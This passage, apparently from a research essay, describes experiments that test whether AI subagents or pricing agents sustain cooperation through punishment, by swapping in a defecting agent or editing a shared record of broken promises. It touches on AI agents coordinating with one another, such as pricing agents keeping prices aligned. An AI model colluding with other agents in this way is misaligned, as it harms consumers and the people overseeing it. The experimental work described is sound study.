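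Finally, the experimenter can replace one subagent with a program that stops cooperating, or that refuses the punishment for doing so, and check whether it earns more than the original. If it does, the subagents aren't in equilibrium, even if their behaviour looks regular. Most of the pricing agents whose competitors' prices were hidden failed this kind of check.

Experimenters already have the tools to do this with separate AI agents. Vaid changed one label in a team's record and measured what the next agent did. An experimenter could also give agents conflicting goals and edit a record of broken promises in the same way. Inside a single neural network, an experimenter would have to find the subagents and then learn how to make one appear to have broken a promise to another.
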